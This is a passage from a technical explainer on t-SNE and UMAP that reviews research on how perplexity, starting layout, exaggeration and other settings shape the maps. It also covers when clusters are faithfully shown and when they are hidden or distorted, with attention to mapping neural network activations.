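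This phase may do most of the grouping. In *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) showed that, for suitable settings, the phase behaves like spectral clustering, a family of methods that find groups by applying linear algebra to a network of neighbours. They ran t-SNE on 10,000 images of handwritten digits with an exaggeration factor of about 1,000, a tenth of the number of points. The clusters had already formed by the time the exaggeration ended, and the remaining steps mainly rearranged them. They leave open whether the standard factor of 12 works in the same way.

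The steps lead to a local minimum, an arrangement that no small movement can improve, although a very different arrangement might be better. For example, Linderman and Steinerberger ran t-SNE with default settings on points along a straight line in three dimensions. The random start left parts of the line interlocked after the first contraction, and the later steps couldn't untangle them. With a much larger exaggeration factor and a smaller step size, t-SNE recovered the line.

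t-SNE's loss can have many local minima, so different runs can produce different maps. Van der Maaten and Hinton call this a major weakness, since some older methods have a loss with a single minimum and always give the same answer. But they argue that a local minimum of a loss that captures what people want from a picture is often better than the global minimum of a loss that doesn't. They also found that map quality varied little from run to run. Two maps of similar quality can still place their clusters differently.

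t-SNE optimises the coordinates themselves and doesn't learn a formula that turns a vector into a position. A researcher who has mapped 10,000 activations and then records one more has no direct way to place it on the map. Some variants train a neural network to compute the positions, which solves this problem.

### Large collections

The basic t-SNE algorithm goes through every pair of points at every step. Ten thousand points form about 50 million pairs, and a million form about 500 billion. Van der Maaten and Hinton considered the algorithm infeasible for data sets much larger than 10,000 points.

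The attraction is easy to speed up because most affinities are practically zero. Modern software keeps only each point's nearest neighbours, usually three times the perplexity (90 for a perplexity of 30), and often finds them with a fast approximate search. The repulsion is harder to speed up because it acts between all pairs. Van der Maaten's 2014 version uses the Barnes-Hut method from astronomy, which treats a distant group of points as a single point. *Efficient Algorithms for t-distributed Stochastic Neighborhood Embedding* (2017) introduced FIt-SNE, which lays a grid over the map, computes the repulsion between grid positions with a fast Fourier transform, and interpolates to get the force on each real point. For a two-dimensional map of a million points, FIt-SNE was 30 times as fast as Barnes-Hut.

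The computation needed for the repulsion then grows only in proportion to the number of points, as explained in *BH-tsNET, FIt-tsNET, L-tsNET* (2025), which adapts the method to drawing networks. According to de Bodt and colleagues, current software handles tens of millions of points. The approximations introduce small errors, which are probably a minor concern. *The Fast Kernel Transform* (2021) offers a more accurate way to compute the same sums, but says t-SNE may not need the accuracy because its goal is a picture.

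### How UMAP works

UMAP's formulas come from topology and look quite unlike those of t-SNE. But as McInnes and colleagues describe it, UMAP in practice has the same two stages as t-SNE. It weights the links between neighbours, then arranges the points using attraction and repulsion.

UMAP finds the k nearest neighbours of each point, 15 by default. If ρᵢ is the distance from point i to its nearest neighbour, a neighbour at distance d gets the weight

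exp(−(d − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

The nearest neighbour always has a weight of 1. UMAP adjusts σᵢ until the weights add up to log₂ k, which is about 3.9 for 15 neighbours. If a pair has weight a in one direction and b in the other, UMAP combines them into a + b − ab, so 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.86. If neither point is on the other's list, the pair has a weight of 0.

UMAP usually starts the map from a spectral layout computed from the weighted links. It then goes through the links in many rounds, using each one with a probability that matches its weight. When it uses a link, it pulls the two ends together and pushes one of them away from a few randomly chosen points, 5 by default. These random pushes, called negative sampling, replace the repulsion between all pairs. UMAP also has no counterpart to Z, so it doesn't need a sum over the whole map.

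The shortcut has a large side effect. McInnes and colleagues present UMAP as minimising a cross-entropy, a loss that compares the weight of each pair with its similarity on the map. In that loss, almost every pair of non-neighbours repels with a weight of about 1. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, calculated the repulsion that the sampling produces on average. The weight for a pair is

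r = (sᵢ + sⱼ)m / 2n

where sᵢ is the sum of the weights on point i's links and m is the number of random points per pull. For 10,000 points and default settings, r is about 0.002. On a set of gene measurements from worm cells, the largest value was 0.0043, while the stated loss implies an average of 0.9999.

Such weak repulsion erases most of the detail in the weights. The best map similarity for a pair with weight v is v / (v + r). With r = 0.002, this is 0.998 for a strong link with a weight of 1 and 0.98 for a weak link with a weight of 0.1. UMAP therefore pulls all the points on a neighbour list almost equally close. Damrich and Hamprecht tested this on the worm cells by inverting the weights, so that the most distant neighbour on each list had the largest weight. The map looked much the same, and was if anything more compact.

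They also ran UMAP on 1,000 points spread evenly over a two-dimensional ring, which needed no reduction, and started it from the points' original positions. UMAP still narrowed the band of the ring until it was nearly a line. Thin strands on a UMAP map may therefore come from the algorithm rather than the data.

UMAP would not necessarily work better if it optimised its stated loss. Böhm and colleagues wrote a version without negative sampling, and repulsion dominated the resulting map. In their view, UMAP's compact clusters are a lucky consequence of negative sampling.

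### Which differences between the methods matter

If the main difference is the strength of attraction, t-SNE with more attraction should look like UMAP. Böhm and colleagues tested this by applying the exaggeration factor until the end of the run. On 70,000 images of handwritten digits, standard t-SNE nearly filled the map with ten clusters. With a factor of 4, the clusters shrank, similar digits such as 4, 7 and 9 moved together, and the map closely resembled UMAP's. With a factor of 30, all the clusters joined up. On most of their datasets, UMAP's map was most similar to t-SNE's with a factor between 4 and 15.

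Stronger attraction made the local detail less accurate. In standard t-SNE, 34% of a digit image's 15 nearest neighbours in the original space were still among its nearest on the map. When the attraction was multiplied by 4, the share was 12%, and UMAP's was similar.

*From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (Damrich, Böhm and colleagues, 2022) explains the resemblance through Z. t-SNE computes Z from the map, while UMAP's sampling has the same effect as fixing it at n(n − 1) / 2m. For the 70,000 digits, this fixed value is about 7,000 times the number of points, compared with roughly 100 times in t-SNE. Neighbours have to sit much closer together to match such a large constant.

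They then built a version of t-SNE in which the user sets the constant. With t-SNE's value it produced a map like t-SNE's, and with UMAP's value a map like UMAP's. This experiment is stronger evidence than the mathematical argument, which assumes that the map can reproduce the affinities perfectly. The other differences between the methods turned out to matter much less:

| Part of the algorithm | t-SNE | UMAP | What happens if it changes |
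|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of neighbours | Gaussian | Exponential | Equal weights for 15 neighbours give nearly the same maps in both methods |
| Similarity on the map | 1 / (1 + d²) | About 1 / (1 + 1.6d¹·⁸) | UMAP with t-SNE's formula gives a similar map |
| Repulsion | All pairs, divided by Z | A few random points per pull | Clusters become tighter or looser, and may merge |

Speed is no longer a clear reason to prefer UMAP either, since Böhm and colleagues found modern versions of the two comparable.

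If a map hardly changes when every neighbour on a point's list gets equal weight, it depends mainly on which points are on the lists. Removing an oversized coordinate from the activation vectors or standardising them can change those lists, so either step may alter the map more than switching between t-SNE and UMAP would.

The balance of attraction and repulsion determines which structure stands out. Böhm and colleagues generated 20 groups of points in a row, each overlapping slightly with the next, and mapped them from a random start without early exaggeration. Standard t-SNE showed 20 separate clusters but lost their order. Multiplying the attraction by 30 recovered the order but made the individual groups almost invisible. They recommend standard t-SNE for fine clusters and stronger attraction for continuous structure, such as change over time. Consistent with this, UMAP separated the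 large topics more clearly in de Bodt and colleagues' maps of Wikipedia, while t-SNE brought out subtopics such as individual countries.

UMAP is more commonly used than t-SNE when the output should have more than two or three dimensions. t-SNE's heavy tail makes up for the lack of room in a plane, but in more dimensions the tail holds a much larger share of the total probability. Van der Maaten and Hinton warn that t-SNE may then preserve neighbours less well, and they suggest using a curve with a lighter tail.

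## How settings change a t-SNE map

Perplexity changes the loss that t-SNE minimises, and so does exaggeration if it lasts the whole run. The starting positions, learning rate and number of steps don't change the loss, but they affect which of its many local minima a run ends in. De Bodt and colleagues compare adjusting perplexity to focusing a microscope, since different values reveal different structure. They advise leaving most optimisation settings at their defaults, but those defaults vary between programs.

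### Perplexity

Perplexity sets roughly how many neighbours attract each point. If it is too low, the map can show groups that don't exist in the data. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) mapped 500 points drawn from a single bell-shaped cloud in 100 dimensions. The map showed pronounced clumps at a perplexity of 2, but at 30 the points spread out almost evenly.

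The clumps appear because each point has only about two effective neighbours. The links between neighbours form many small, unconnected fragments, which repulsion pushes apart. Real groups can break up in the same way. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) mapped three well-separated groups of 50 points each. At a perplexity of 2, each group split into many small pieces, but at 5 the links held each group together.

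Perplexity can also be too high for the size of a group. A point in a group of 50 has only 49 other members near it, so at any perplexity above 49 its Gaussian must widen to include points from other groups. Van der Hoorn and colleagues measured this effect after dropping the weakest links, which held a tenth of the total affinity. Up to a perplexity of 68, all the remaining links were within groups. At 80, about 8% of a typical point's affinity went to other groups, and at 149, 63% did. The data had 150 points, so 149 is the highest possible perplexity, at which each point has the same affinity to every other point.

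Wattenberg and colleagues also mapped three groups of 50 points, with one pair of groups five times as far apart as another. At a perplexity of 50, the map showed the spacing well. Lower values made the groups look equally far apart, and a value of 100 made one group look much smaller than the others.

Small groups of related features are common in neural networks. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has 12 feature directions, one for each month of the year. At the default perplexity of 30, some of the attraction on each month must come from unrelated features, so the months may not form their own island on the map.

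The usual perplexity range of 5 to 50 may also be too low for noisy data. Lin and Fukuyama (2023), in *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise*, scored maps by trustworthiness, which penalises points that are neighbours on the map but not in the reference data. They scored each map against both the noisy data that t-SNE received and the signal without the noise. In one test with 500 points on two interlocked rings, a perplexity of 40 scored best against the noisy data and 80 scored best against the signal, and only the map at 80 separated the rings.

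In all ten comparisons, the best perplexity was higher when maps were judged against the signal than against the noisy data, but in real data the signal had to be guessed. For 864 cells, the best perplexity was 120 when the signal was taken to be the leading five PCA directions and 60 when it was taken to be the leading ten, compared with 40 to 50 for the noisy data. This method also gives higher scores to maps that agree with PCA, which is a drawback if the structure of interest lies outside the leading directions.

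### The same perplexity with more points

With a perplexity of 30, each point is attracted to roughly 30 neighbours, which is 6% of a collection of 500 points but only 0.006% of 500,000. If each collection has ten equal groups, a point is attracted to more than half of its group in the small collection, but to fewer than one in a thousand members of its group in the large one. The large map can show much finer detail, but it contains little information about how the parts of a group fit together.

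When Wattenberg and colleagues enlarged their three groups from 50 to 200 points each, none of the perplexities they tried, up to 100, produced the correct spacing. James Melville, one of UMAP's creators, later repeated the example with higher perplexities and got a good map when the perplexity matched the group size.

Some researchers therefore scale perplexity with the number of points. Lin and Fukuyama mention suggestions as high as 1% of the sample size, and *Efficient and Robust Bayesian Selection of Hyperparameters in Dimension Reduction for Visualization* (2023) divides perplexity by the number of points to make samples of different sizes comparable. For 500,000 points, 1% would be a perplexity of 5,000. Software that keeps three times as many neighbours as the perplexity would have to store 15,000 for each point, which is rarely practical. For smaller collections, some programs can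 average the affinities from two perplexities, such as 30 and a value equal to 1% of the sample size, to keep both fine and coarse structure.

Sampling has a similar effect to raising the perplexity. Lin and Fukuyama cite a finding that a map of a sample looks like a map of the full data made at the sample's perplexity divided by the sampled fraction. By that rule, a map of a 1% sample at perplexity 30 resembles a map of the full collection at 3,000. A trial on a sample is therefore a poor preview of the full map at the same setting. Matching the full map at perplexity 30 would require a perplexity of 0.3 on the sample, which is impossible because perplexity can't go below 1.

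### Starting positions and seeds

t-SNE's forces act mainly between near neighbours, so they do little to correct a bad overall arrangement. Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, demonstrated this with 7,000 points on a slightly noisy circle. From random positions, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP a torn tangle. When t-SNE started from PCA and UMAP from its usual spectral layout, both recovered the circle.

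Kobak and Linderman were responding to Becht and colleagues, who concluded from a 2019 comparison that UMAP preserves large-scale structure better than t-SNE and gives more consistent maps. Becht and colleagues had started UMAP from a spectral layout and t-SNE from random positions. Kobak and Linderman added the two missing combinations, using the same three datasets, of 320,000 to 820,000 cells, and the same two measures. The first measure is the correlation between distances in the original space and distances on the map. The second is the correlation between points' coordinates on a map of a random subsample and their coordinates on the full map, ignoring mirror images.

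| Method and start | Distance correlation, three datasets | Reproducibility, three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| UMAP, spectral | 0.70, 0.57, 0.30 | 0.94, 0.98, 0.49 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.59, 0.66, 0.28 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.92 |
| UMAP, random | 0.41, 0.38, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.21, 0.22 |
| t-SNE, random | 0.32, 0.36, 0.18 | 0.29, 0.33, 0.06 |

t-SNE and UMAP both did poorly with random starting positions, and each did better than the other on some datasets when the starting positions were informative. The starting positions therefore account for essentially all of UMAP's supposed advantage. The reproducibility results need careful interpretation because PCA gives nearly the same starting layout for a large subsample as for the full data, and maps that start out similar tend to end up similar, whether or not they are accurate.

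A PCA start can only give the map structure that the first two principal components capture. Those components held very little of the variance in de Bodt and colleagues' Wikipedia vectors, so the large-scale layout of such a map is still unreliable. An extreme outlier makes this worse, because if the first component mostly separates one huge first-token vector from the rest, all the other points start in almost the same position.

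When t-SNE starts from random positions, the seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, can affect where whole clusters land. *Optimal Transport Meets t-SNE* (2026) compared starts for several variants of t-SNE on gene data. From random starts, the major clusters were recognisable under all three seeds, but their relative positions changed. PCA and spectral starts each reproduced their own layout. Average quality scores changed by no more than about 0.0065, so a good score doesn't mean that the arrangement of clusters is stable.

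Sometimes changing the random seed changes the clusters themselves. *CosMAP* (2026) describes a method related to UMAP that, when started from random positions, split some clusters of handwritten digits or failed to separate them, depending on the seed. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE on points along a knotted loop, five times at a perplexity of 2 and five times at 50. Three of the five maps at 2 broke the loop, while all five at 50 looked the same apart from rotation and reflection.

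*ScaleMAP* (2026) notes that UMAP can give slightly different results even with the same seed, because UMAP programs often update points in parallel, in an order that varies from run to run. According to *ibUMAP* (2026), HDBSCAN clusters computed from such maps can change even when the overall layout looks similar.

### Exaggeration, learning rate and number of steps

Early exaggeration rarely needs adjusting. Keeping some exaggeration until the end of the optimisation has a much larger effect, and Böhm and colleagues did this to make t-SNE maps resemble UMAP maps. Late exaggeration shrinks clusters, so their compactness on the map is partly a product of the setting. It is most useful for datasets well above 100,000 points, where clusters on a standard map expand until hardly any white space separates them. A factor of about 4 is common for datasets of that size.

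t-SNE multiplies the gradient by the learning rate to get the size of each step. According to the documentation for *TSNE* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, too low a rate can leave most points in a dense cloud, and too high a rate can produce a ball of evenly spaced points. The right rate depends on the number of points. All the affinities add up to 1, so with ten times as many points, each point's share is about a tenth as large. The forces shrink accordingly, so a learning rate that suited the smaller collection moves the points too slowly.

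For years the usual default for the learning rate, or step size, was 200, whatever the number of points. In large collections this could split a single cluster into pieces scattered across the map. A better rule is to divide the number of points by 12, which gives about 41,700 for 500,000 points. Scikit-learn now applies this rule automatically, but it defines the learning rate differently, so its 200 equals 800 in most other programs. Copying a value between programs can therefore change the step size fourfold.

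A run also needs enough steps for the map to stabilise. When Wattenberg and colleagues stopped t-SNE after 10, 20, 60 and 120 steps on two simple clusters, the clusters looked like lines or even single points. They found no number of steps that suits all data and used 5,000 for most of their examples. The usual default is 1,000. If doubling the number of steps visibly changes the map, the shorter run was too short.

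These optimisation settings may hardly matter on small collections. *Joint Characterization of Multiscale Information in High Dimensional Data* (Sousa and Small, 2021) varied early exaggeration, learning rate and the number of steps over the suggested range for each on a test dataset. None had an effect comparable to perplexity's.

Current defaults have removed some of the old problems. Scikit-learn has used PCA starts and the automatic learning rate since version 1.2, and openTSNE, another Python program, also starts from PCA. But NVIDIA's *TSNE*, which runs on graphics processors, still starts from random positions, so "t-SNE with default settings" in a paper could mean either kind of start. *MEDAL* (2026) points out that even the same perplexity can give different results in different programs, because they differ in how they search for neighbours, how precisely they match the perplexity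 and how they compute the gradient.

### UMAP's n_neighbors and min_dist

UMAP's closest equivalent to perplexity is n_neighbors, the number of neighbours it uses for each point. Low values bring out small clumps, while high values draw related groups together.

Lin and Fukuyama compared values of 15, 50 and 70 on 2,600 blood cells. As the value rose, the B cells moved closer to the T cells and natural killer cells, which belong to the same broad family. At 15 and 50, the map showed three clusters of dendritic cells, another cell type, but at 70 it showed two. PCA and standard clustering measures did not show whether there were two groups or three. The three clusters on the maps didn't match the three groups that k-means found in the data, because UMAP had split one loose group across two clusters.

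The perplexity test on 864 cells doesn't establish the best value. It covered values from 10 to 300, and 300 scored best against the estimated signal, so an even larger value might have done better.

The other main setting, min_dist, is roughly the smallest distance at which UMAP places neighbouring points on the map, and its default is 0.1. It changes the similarity curve on the map but not the neighbour lists or their weights. When it is near 0, points pack into tight clumps and thin strands. At 0.5 or more, the same groups look looser and may touch. Two UMAP maps built from the same links can therefore differ greatly in how compact their clusters look.

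### Choosing perplexity automatically

Comparing losses makes sense only between t-SNE runs with the same perplexity. As Cao and Wang (2017) explain in *Automatic Selection of t-SNE Perplexity*, the loss usually falls as perplexity rises, because the affinities become more even and easier to match. If we chose the perplexity with the lowest loss, the map would often be a shapeless blob. *The GALAH survey* (2017), a study of stars, suggests repeating t-SNE at the same perplexity and keeping the map with the lowest loss. Even that map may not have the best large-scale layout, because the loss depends only weakly on it.

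Cao and Wang add a penalty for high perplexity and choose the value that minimises

S = 2C + log(n) × perplexity / n

where C is the final loss and n the number of points. With 1,000 points, raising the perplexity from 30 to 300 adds about 1.9 to the penalty, so the loss must fall by more than 0.93 to justify it. With 500,000 points, a fall of 0.004 is enough. The rule may therefore favour very high perplexities for large collections, but Cao and Wang tested it only on three sets of 200 to 1,797 images.

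To test the rule, Cao and Wang had eight machine-learning practitioners each compare 30 pairs of maps per dataset and choose the one that seemed to reveal more structure. The rule's choices came close to the practitioners' preferences on these small datasets, but the test did not measure whether the preferred maps were more accurate. The weight of the penalty is somewhat arbitrary. Cao and Wang support it with an argument about the number of bits needed to describe the data, but working through their figures gives a penalty about four times as large as the one they use.

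Van der Hoorn and colleagues use known labels instead. Their method looks for the perplexity at which links mostly join points with the same label and hold each labelled group together, so it doesn't need to draw any maps. They tried it on 19,029 nerve-fibre paths from a brain, in eight classes. The default perplexity of 30 broke classes into pieces, and the method's recommended value was 606. No single perplexity suited all eight classes, because one needed 1,331 to hold together fully, and at that value some of the others began to crowd together.

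This method is useful for finding out why an expected group is missing from a map, but it can't provide independent evidence for the group. If a researcher picks the perplexity that best separates truthful from false answers, the separation on the map is partly a result of that choice.

Other selectors check for instability. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) scores how abruptly a point's map position would jump if its vector changed slightly. High scores scattered randomly over the map suggest false small clusters, and the paper recommends a perplexity near the point beyond which raising it helps little. Selectors can also be unstable themselves. *MEDAL* reports that scDEED, a tool that detects dubious placements by comparison with randomised data, chose different settings under three random seeds even though the maps it was evaluating did not change.

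### Picking and reporting a map

A researcher who tries six perplexities, five seeds and three layers has 90 maps. Publishing only the map in which the colours separate best is like repeating an experiment 90 times and reporting only the best result. Suppose the vectors carry no information about the property the colours represent, but each map still has a 5% chance of appearing to separate them. Among 20 independent maps, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Maps of the same vectors are not independent, so the true chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

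Choosing a map by eye also favours settings that produce clearly separated islands. De Bodt and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred maps that "catch the eye", and maps with clear separation between classes were more likely to do so. Very low perplexity, strong exaggeration and a small min_dist can all make islands more distinct without any change in the data.

A paper should give the software version and all the settings, including the starting positions of the points, so that readers can judge the result. De Bodt and colleagues also ask researchers to report the range of settings they tried and how the results varied, and to include more maps in a supplement. It helps to say how many maps the researcher made and how they chose the one in the main text. A useful report might read: "We tried perplexities of 10, 30, 100 and 300 with five random starts each. The two groups were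 separate in 17 of the 20 maps; the three exceptions were all at perplexity 300."

To isolate the effect of one setting, *LambdaLens* (2026) starts the runs it compares from the same positions and aligns the finished layouts before measuring how far points moved. Otherwise, a different start or a rotation could look like an effect of the setting.

Repeating a run with new seeds is a weak check when every run starts from the same PCA layout, because the maps will agree almost automatically. Mapping a new sample of texts is a better check. The researcher can choose the settings on one half of the texts, then map the other half once with those settings and publish that map, whatever it looks like.

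## What a t-SNE map preserves and what it distorts

Several mathematical results show that t-SNE separates clusters on the map if the data meet certain conditions. Other results show that a map with perfectly separated clusters can also come from data with almost no separation, so clusters that look distinct on the map may be much less distinct in the data.

### Conditions that guarantee visible clusters

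Linderman and Steinerberger proved that during early exaggeration, the points of a cluster contract rapidly into a small ball on the map. Their proof has three conditions. The points must start very close together. The exaggeration factor multiplied by the step size must fall in a certain range, which the older default settings satisfy for up to about 20,000 points. Finally, every two points in the same cluster must have an affinity of at least

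pᵢⱼ ≥ 1 / (10nm)

where n is the number of points in the collection and m the number in the cluster. If every point spread its affinity evenly over its own cluster, each pair would have an affinity of about 1/(nm), so the condition requires every pair to have at least a tenth of an even share. The ball can stay larger if the cluster's points also have affinity with points in other clusters.

This proof doesn't rule out that two clusters contract to the same place, although Linderman and Steinerberger consider that extremely unlikely from a random start. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, closed the gap by also tracking the centres of the clusters. They call a cluster fully visible if any two of its points are at most half as far apart on the map as either is from any point outside the cluster. t-SNE with early exaggeration makes every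 cluster visible, with high probability, under these conditions:

- Every cluster has at least a tenth of the average number of points.
- Distances within a cluster are all similar. For some number b, every squared distance is at least b / (1 + γ), and each point has at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of b.
- The squared distance between points in different clusters is at least 1 + γ log n times the larger of the two clusters' values of b.

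The number γ sets how much the distances within a cluster may vary, and a larger γ requires the clusters to be farther apart. With γ = 0.1 and 10,000 points, two points from different clusters must be at least 1.4 times as far apart as typical points in the same cluster.

In many dimensions, t-SNE can separate round clusters whose centres are much closer together than their radii. For equally large Gaussian clusters with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, Arora and colleagues showed that the distance between centres only has to grow roughly as d^(1/4), where d is the number of dimensions, while the radius of each cluster grows as √d. In 768 dimensions, d^(1/4) is about 5 and √d is about 28. Even two Gaussians with the same centre can give a partly correct map. If one is between 1.5 and 10 times as wide as the other, nearly all of the narrower one forms a visible cluster.

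### Real clusters that don't appear

Real data rarely meet these conditions. For example, in a cluster of 1,000 points at a perplexity of 30, modern software keeps about 90 neighbours for each point, so most pairs in the cluster have an affinity of exactly zero and fail Linderman and Steinerberger's condition.

Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, checked the conditions on several datasets. In a standard set of handwritten digits, 48% of the pairs of points within clusters had too little affinity. For two clusters shaped like interlocking half-moons, the share was 92%, because points at opposite ends of a curved cluster are far apart. Linderman and Steinerberger's own example, also a set of digits, failed too. Arora and colleagues' separation condition failed on all seven datasets, for every value of γ that Yang and colleagues tested.

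The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so t-SNE can still succeed when they are not met. Maps of handwritten digits show clear clusters, but Yang and colleagues found five real datasets, with 58,000 to 11 million points, where t-SNE did not show the main clusters. To confirm that the clusters existed, they sorted the table of affinities by cluster and saw that the high values were concentrated within clusters. Three of the maps each looked like a diamond full of small fragments. The map of a million cells was close to a single ball, and the map of 11 million simulated particle collisions was a tangle.

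They then tried to fix the three smallest cases by varying the perplexity from 10 to 150, changing the shape of the similarity curve on the map, and using two other optimisation algorithms. None of these changes brought out the main clusters, even though the other algorithms usually reached a lower loss. A different method, Stochastic Cluster Embedding, did show the clusters, and its maps had a higher t-SNE loss than t-SNE's own maps. On these datasets, t-SNE's loss is lower for maps in which the main clusters are hard to see, so poor optimisation doesn't explain the failure.

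However, all five collections are large, and even a perplexity of 150 covers only a tiny part of a cluster with tens of thousands of points. Yang and colleagues also didn't test exaggeration that lasts the whole run, which pulls fragments together and is common for collections of this size. Their results are a good reason to distrust a shapeless map made with standard settings, but they don't rule out that another version of t-SNE would have worked.

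### The same map from strong and weak clusters

A map with clear clusters also has to be read carefully, because t-SNE ignores any constant added to all the squared distances. Recall the point with two neighbours at squared distances 1 and 4. Adding 100 to both leaves its affinities unchanged but makes the two distances almost equal:

| | Original | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distances | 1, 4 | 101, 104 |
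| Distances | 1, 2 | 10.05, 10.20 |
| Ratio of distances | 2 | 1.015 |
| Affinities | 0.953, 0.047 | 0.953, 0.047 |

The second neighbour was twice as far away as the first and is now only 1.5% farther away, but this change doesn't affect t-SNE's output. Perplexity depends only on the affinities, so the search for σ also ends at the same value.

Points with these new distances always exist, because we can give each point a new dimension of its own, in which its coordinate is √50 and every other point's is 0. This adds 50 + 50 = 100 to the squared distance between any two points.

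*T-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this property to prove that you can't tell from a map how strong the clusters are. For any dataset divided into clusters, and any fraction between 0 and 1, there is another dataset that has exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity, but whose silhouette score is that fraction of the original score.

For example, suppose every point is 1 unit from the other points in its group and 2 units from those in the other group. The silhouette score is (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5. If we add 100 to all the squared distances, the score falls to (10.20 − 10.05) / 10.20, or about 0.015, but the map stays the same. In the most extreme case that Bergam and colleagues describe, a map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 is the best possible map for a series of datasets whose own scores range from almost 0 to almost 1.

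They also built such an "impostor" for real measurements of 2,638 blood cells. Its map was almost indistinguishable from the map of the real cells, although the clusters in the impostor data were far less separated. UMAP also gave similar clusters for both datasets, but in different positions. Running PCA first breaks the exact equivalence, because PCA changes the distances. In a test on 1,000 points from two Gaussians, Bergam and colleagues still got similar maps from data with very different silhouette scores.

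The impostor does keep each point's nearest neighbours, because adding a constant to all the distances doesn't change their order. The groups on the map are real in the sense that points are closer to members of their own group than to others, but the map doesn't show whether they are closer by half or by 1%.

Ignoring the constant can help, because noise in many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. Suppose two squared distances are 100 and 400, and we add independent noise with a variance of 0.5 to each of the 1,000 coordinates of every point. Both squared distances rise by about 1,000, give or take 50 or 60. The ratio of the distances falls from 2 to about 1.13, but the difference between the squared distances is still about 300, and t-SNE depends on that difference. Bergam and colleagues show this with two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. The distances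 became nearly equal as the number of dimensions rose, but the map still showed two clusters.

When a t-SNE map shows clear islands but the silhouette score in the original space is low, the groups may differ very little, or noise may be hiding a real difference that t-SNE has recovered. The map looks the same in both cases, so researchers need other tests to tell which explanation is right.

### Different maps from nearly identical data

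The same property means that tiny differences in the data can produce completely different maps. If we take any two datasets of 200 points, add a very large constant to the squared distances in both, and then rescale them, every distance becomes almost 1. The datasets are now nearly identical, but each still gives the same map as before. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this with 200 points whose squared distances were all within about 1% of the same value. By changing these distances slightly, they could make t-SNE produce strikingly different maps.

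Those changes were chosen deliberately, and random errors of the same size would not usually turn one chosen picture into another. Activations are probably less vulnerable than this example, since their intrinsic dimension is often around 20 and their distances vary by much more than 1%. But the result is a reason to check how much the distances vary before trusting a map.

Adding a single point can also badly distort a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussians in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. When they added one point at the mean of the others, the two clusters disappeared. Adding the same point hardly changed a PCA plot of the data.

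The added point has this effect because the centre of a high-dimensional cloud is closer to every point than the points are to one another. With a variance of 1 in each of 2,000 dimensions, two points from the same Gaussian are about √4,000 ≈ 63 units apart, but each is about √2,000 ≈ 45 units from the centre. If the centres of the two Gaussians are fairly close together, the added point becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every other point.

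At a perplexity of 30, the added point also receives a large share of the affinity. The Gaussian around each point has to widen until it covers 30 effective neighbours, which makes it reach points in both groups. If the remaining affinity were spread evenly over the other 399 points, the added point would receive about 55% of the total. Every point is then attracted much more strongly to the added point than to its own group.

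The effect is stronger at lower perplexities. Bergam and colleagues prove that at a perplexity of 1, one added point can make clustered data with a silhouette score of 0.42 indistinguishable from data in which all points are equally far apart. In their experiments, one added point still hid the clusters in a dataset of 5,000 points. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, but adding several could considerably change the shape of its clusters.

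They ran a similar test on text. RoBERTa, a language model, turned 2,225 BBC news articles on business, entertainment, politics, sport and technology into vectors of 1,024 numbers. They then added 220 points that connected different topics, made by averaging randomly chosen articles with the centre of a large group of articles. These points roughly halved the map's silhouette score, measured only on the real articles and their topics. Adding 1,100 distant outliers instead did not degrade the topic clusters.

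The 220 points were designed to cause problems, so the test doesn't show how often this happens by accident. But researchers could create similar points unintentionally, for example by adding each topic's average vector to the collection as a landmark, or by including many short, generic texts whose vectors lie near the centre. It is safer to compute the map without the averages and mark them afterwards.

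### Outliers

The outliers did little harm to the BBC map because t-SNE pulls remote points towards the rest. A point's affinities in the original space add up to at least 1/(2n), however remote the point is. On the map, the corresponding sum shrinks as the point moves away, so a distant point is attracted to the others more than it is repelled.

Suppose the other points fill a region 10 units across, and an outlier is at least 30 units from all of them. Its affinities on the map add up to at most about 0.11/n, well below their total of 0.5/n in the original space. The net force therefore pulls the outlier inwards, and the map can't settle until the outlier has moved closer.

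Bergam and colleagues derived a limit from this argument. They measure how extreme an outlier is by the width of the empty gap between it and the other points, divided by the diameter of the region those points fill (or by 1, if the diameter is less than 1). On a finished t-SNE map with many points, this number can't exceed about 3.27, no matter how extreme the outlier is in the data. In practice it seldom exceeded 0.2, and some outliers ended up in the middle of the other points.

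One test used 5,050 records of financial activity, including 50 fraudulent ones that were outliers in the original data. PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the ordinary records. UMAP also hides outliers and tends to place them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE more often leaves them at the edge.

A faulty or extremely long activation vector may therefore look like an ordinary member of an island. A histogram of vector lengths or nearest-neighbour distances is a better way to find such vectors, and a PCA plot may also show them.

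### Size, density and gaps

The size of an island is a poor guide to how varied its members are. Suppose there are two well-separated clusters of 500 points, and the second is a copy of the first scaled up ten times. Each point in the wider cluster gets a Gaussian that is also ten times as wide, so the affinities within the two clusters are identical, and nothing in t-SNE's objective favours drawing them at different sizes. On a map of activations, 500 nearly identical uses of "the" could look as varied as 500 different verbs.

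The area of an island depends more on how many points it contains than on how spread out they are in the original space, because all the points repel one another. Density on the map is also misleading, because t-SNE spreads out dense clusters and compresses sparse ones. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) points to den-SNE and densMAP, variants of t-SNE and UMAP that let the viewer compare densities. With standard t-SNE or UMAP, researchers should measure a cluster's spread using distances in the original space.

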